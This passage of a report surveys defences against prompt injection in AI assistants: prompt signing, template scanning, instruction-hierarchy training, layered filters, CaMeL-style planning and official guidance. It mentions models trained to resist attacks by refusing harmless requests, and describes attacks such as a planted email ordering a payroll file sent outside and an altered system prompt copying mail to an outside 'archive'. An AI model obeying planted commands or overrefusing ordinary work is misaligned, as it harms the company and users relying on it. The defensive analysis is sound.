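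A signature check confirms only that somebody approved the text. If an authorised insider approves a harmful edit, the company's system will sign it. Old versions keep their valid signatures, so a check that accepts every prompt the company has ever approved would also accept retired instructions. The check cannot cover a customer's email or a web page that the assistant fetches later, because there is no approved version to compare it with.

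The freight company could store a fingerprint of each tool's description when it approves the tool, but PromptArmor found that suppliers constantly update their connectors. Someone would have to review each update before the assistant could use the tool again.

Fogel and colleagues released a program that extracts the chat template from a downloaded model file and compares it, line by line, with the developer's published version, so an added block of code shows up as a difference. The program also raises false alarms, because many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety rules. The freight company could avoid these by approving its own version once and checking against that. The operators of a public site such as Hugging Face don't know which changes are honest, and GGUF files carry no signatures to show who made them.

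Fogel and colleagues therefore suggest that sites scan for code that checks the user's message for a particular phrase and then adds system text containing instructions. They report that such a scan would have flagged both altered files in their evaluation. But an attacker who expects the scan could disguise the code. Fogel and colleagues also leave open whether either check is practical for a whole site.

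Defences against planted text are a poor substitute for these checks. Fogel and colleagues tested several against their altered templates. Neither marking off tool results with special characters nor adding reminders around the results made a real difference on either set of agent tasks. A warning in the instructions cut the attack's success rate on Mistral 8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

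### Training models to rank their sources

Instruction-hierarchy training is meant to defend against attacks from lower-ranked sources, such as a planted email. Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model. The attacking model received the higher-ranked rule, tried messages that might make GPT-5-Mini break it, and revised them based on the results. The training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the rule, so the attacking model had to find harder messages as GPT-5-Mini improved.

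| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted, OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Attacks resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Correct when developer and user conflict | 83% | 95% |
| Correct when system message and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Wins in chat comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

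The perfect score on the internal test was against a fixed set of attacks. The paid attackers could adapt, and they still broke some tasks after the training. They broke about two-thirds fewer than before, even though their average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. Guo and colleagues also trained a new attacking model against the finished GPT-5-Mini. The attacking model's success rate started low and kept climbing as it trained, so GPT-5-Mini still had weaknesses that a persistent attacker could find.

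The fourth row matters most for a poisoned prompt. When an intruder rewrites the freight company's instructions, the new text has the developer's rank, and only OpenAI's system message ranks higher. The training did not improve results on conflicts between those two ranks.

The last two rows show a modest loss of usefulness. OpenAI lists them under the heading "No capability regressions", which fits the science and mathematics tests in the same table but not these two results. Guo and colleagues call them slight regressions. A company whose customers chat with the model all day might notice a five-point fall in head-to-head comparisons.

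A model can learn to resist attacks by refusing anything that looks suspicious, so the researchers included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, average resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score on safety-sensitive requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who reports only resistance could therefore present a less helpful model as an improvement. Zheng and colleagues used a similar method with fixed attacks in 2025, which Guo and colleagues consider more prone to needless refusals.

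In a later benchmark, which McCauley, Kan and Martin published in July 2026, models still broke the ranking of instructions, most of all in coding tasks (*IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap*, 2026).

### Filters and detectors

Filters look for signs of an attack in the text that enters or leaves the model. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, built a system with three parts:

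- **Input screening** compares the user's message with a list of known attack phrases, then runs a trained classifier to catch unfamiliar wording.
- **Source labelling** scans retrieved passages for planted commands and labels each piece of the context with its origin. The system prompt tells the model to refuse orders from lower-ranked sources.
- **Reply checking** inspects the answer before the user sees it. It blocks replies that closely resemble the system prompt, for example, because they probably leak it.

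The researchers set up a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents and ran it on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested it with 284 attacks and 224 honest questions. For comparison, they tested NeMo Guardrails, a published filtering system.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labelling | 51.8% | 1.3% |
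| Reply checking | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 35.1% | 8.4% |
| All three parts | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The false alarm rate reported for the full system is probably too low. Input screening and source labelling together affected 5.8% of honest questions, and a third check cannot restore questions that the first two have already blocked. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower rate to fewer attacks reaching the last check, but the honest questions contained no attacks. The paper also gives a total of 2,840 attacks, while the three sources it lists add up to 2,240. The fall in successful attacks is large enough that the filters almost certainly helped, but the exact figures are less certain.

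When attacks are rare, most of the questions blocked by a filter with a 5% false alarm rate will be legitimate. Suppose the freight company's assistant gets 2,000 questions a day, two of them malicious. At a false alarm rate of 4.8%, the filter would block about 96 legitimate questions. Even if it caught both attacks, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Staff would soon ignore the alarms or ask the IT department to turn the filter off.

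Speed is less of a problem because the three parts added a median of 61 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 300 to 2,000 milliseconds to answer.

Of the 32 attacks that got through, 12 used wording that the input screen did not recognise. Another eight came from documents containing hints about what the model should do rather than direct orders, so the scanner found no command. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He thinks marking outside text as data can make an attack harder, but that companies should be wary of any product whose maker says it can stop prompt injection.

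Ahmed and colleagues did not test their filters against attackers who could adapt to them. This is a serious omission, because Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that many published defences were much less successful against adaptive attacks than had been reported.

Guo and colleagues tested a reply check against people who could adapt their attacks. A second copy of the trained model read the conversation and judged whether the answer followed the ranking. Attackers broke 19 of 268 tasks with this monitor and 31 of 265 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the monitor also slowed the progress of the researchers' trained attacker, which makes a real benefit more likely.

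Other additions worked less well. Repeating the higher-ranked instructions after the lower-ranked text, or having a second model rewrite the answer, helped the original GPT-5-Mini. On the trained version, such measures brought small gains but a larger loss of usefulness, and some made the model less useful and less resistant to attacks. A company that switches to a better-trained model should retest its old filters before keeping them.

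### Limiting what a misled system can do

Another approach is to accept that a planted command may fool the model and use ordinary code to limit the consequences. David C argues that a designer should judge the risk by asking what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools.

One of the first major designs of this kind was CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It fixes a plan before the system reads any untrusted text, and it attaches labels to data that restrict where the data may go. Dana's request for the Rotterdam hotel limit would go roughly like this:

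1. **Planning.** A model reads only the operator's rules and Dana's request. It writes a short program: search the files for the hotel limit, extract the amount, and email it to the colleague Dana named.
2. **Fetching.** Ordinary software runs the program. The search returns the travel policy and a stranger's email, which contains an order to send the payroll file to an outside address. The software labels each item with its source and with who may receive it.
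3. **Reading.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the passages and returns an amount. If the planted order fools it, it still cannot open the payroll file or send anything.
4. **Checking.** Before sending the email, the software checks the labels. The amount may go to a colleague, and the recipient comes from Dana's own request, so the email goes out. If the recipient's address had come from the stranger's email, the software would block the message or ask Dana to approve it.

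The planted order fails because the plan has no step for opening the payroll file, and nothing the second model reads can add one. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because the protection works without recognising it. The protection still requires correct code and sensible rules. Anthropic also used ordinary code to restrict which web addresses Claude could open, and Ayush Paul got data out through an exception in that restriction.

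Planning ahead makes some tasks difficult or impossible. If Dana asks the assistant to file an expense claim the way the travel policy directs, the steps are in a document the planning model is not allowed to read. "Do whatever this customer needs" is harder still, because the customer, an outsider, decides what the assistant should do. The company could let the assistant make a new plan after reading such text, but then the text would influence the plan. It could also ask Dana to approve each unusual step, but that works only if Dana reads the requests, and people who see many of them tend to approve them without reading. Somebody also has to write the rules for every tool and keep them up to date.

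False information also gets through. If the stranger's email gives the wrong hotel limit, the second model may extract it, and the system will send that wrong limit to the right colleague. The software could warn Dana that the limit came from outside the company, but it cannot check whether the limit is correct.

CaMeL does not help when an intruder alters the trusted instructions. Suppose the intruder adds an instruction to the system prompt to copy every email to an outside "archive". The planning model would treat this as the company's own rule and include the copying step in each plan. A check on the source of the outside address would pass because the system prompt is trusted. A separate rule against sending files outside the company might still stop the copy, if the intruder could not edit that rule too. An altered chat template causes the same problem because it can add text to what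 the planning model reads. A poisoned tool description also does so if the planning model relies on it.

### Combining layers

Large companies use several of these defences together. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects the Gemini assistant in products such as Gmail and Docs. Some layers are fixed rules. The software asks users to confirm certain actions, cleans up web addresses, and restricts which tools the assistant may combine. Cleaning up addresses is meant to prevent leaks like EchoLeak.

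Other layers are models that look for attacks, and Google also trains Gemini itself to ignore planted commands. One advantage of the fixed rules is that Google can change a setting in response to a new attack much faster than it can retrain a model.

Google's staff collect new attacks from their own testers, automated tools, outside researchers whom Google pays for reports, and public disclosures. They generate variations of each attack, use some to retrain the defences and keep others for testing. To measure a defence, they run simulated attacks on Workspace with the defence switched on and then off. This is a sensible test, but Gavish gives no success rates or false alarm rates, so customers can't tell how much protection each defence adds. Gavish also says that training made attacks on Gemini less successful without reducing its efficiency, but gives no figures to support this.

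Ahmed and colleagues' figures give some idea of what layers can do together. If each of their three parts stopped the same share of attacks whatever the others did, the share that got through all three would be

71.4% × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17.3%.

The measured figure was 11.3%, so the parts complemented one another somewhat better than the calculation implied. One reason is that input screening sees only the user's message, while the other two parts can also catch attacks hidden in documents. The calculation applies to attacks written without knowledge of the defences. Someone who can test a message against all three parts and revise it may find wording that passes every one, which would reduce the benefit of adding layers.

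### Official advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre treats prompt injection as a risk that companies have to manage through design and operation. In a December 2025 post, it recommends keeping enough records to notice an attack in progress. An attacker will usually need several tries, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. The Centre also warns that if companies adopt language models widely without planning for this flaw, the result could resemble SQL injection, which caused a decade of break-ins before safer methods became standard.

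In spring 2026, the centre and agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on agents, which is introduced in NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the British summary warns against giving agents overly broad access to systems, data and tools. It also notes that agents can act faster than people can review their actions, which is a problem for any defence that relies on human approval.

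The US standards agency, NIST, has moved in a similar direction. In June 2026, it announced a mathematical proof, based on the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). In November, it published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December and is not yet final guidance (NIST, 2026).

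### Reducing the rate or limiting the damage

A simple formula separates what the two main approaches do. If an assistant faces *n* attacks a year, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a success costs *L* on average, then

expected yearly loss = *n* × *p* × *L*.

Training and filters reduce *p*, while restrictions on tools and data reduce *L*. If the freight company receives 100 malicious emails a year and 1% succeed, it can expect one successful attack a year. Better training that cut the rate to 0.3% would reduce that to about one every three years. That may still be too many if a successful attack exposes the whole payroll file. But if the email program can send only to company addresses, the same attack might do nothing worse than send a colleague a confusing message.

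The case for reducing the rate is that it helps with almost every harm from planted text, including bad advice that no restriction on tools would prevent, and doesn't limit what the assistant can do. The objection is that nobody knows *p* for the next attacker. A company that relied on Claude Opus 5's results against Gray Swan's older attacker would have badly underestimated the risk from the stronger one.

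Restrictions hold up better against an improved attacker, because planted text, however persuasive, cannot make an email program send data to outside addresses it cannot reach. But they also remove more functions, and a company will be tempted to relax them whenever they interfere with useful work. They are therefore most worthwhile for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending out private files, paying a new supplier or deleting data. For drafting a reply or summarising the travel policy, a well-trained model and a moderate filter are probably enough, because a person can correct the occasional mistake.

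Neither approach replaces the need to control who can edit the prompt. An intruder who rewrites it benefits from the model's training to obey its operator, and may never trigger a filter that looks for commands in email. Restrictions in separate code can still prevent some damage, but only if the account that edits the prompt cannot also change the restrictions. The freight company could do this fairly cheaply by having different people manage the prompt and the restrictions.
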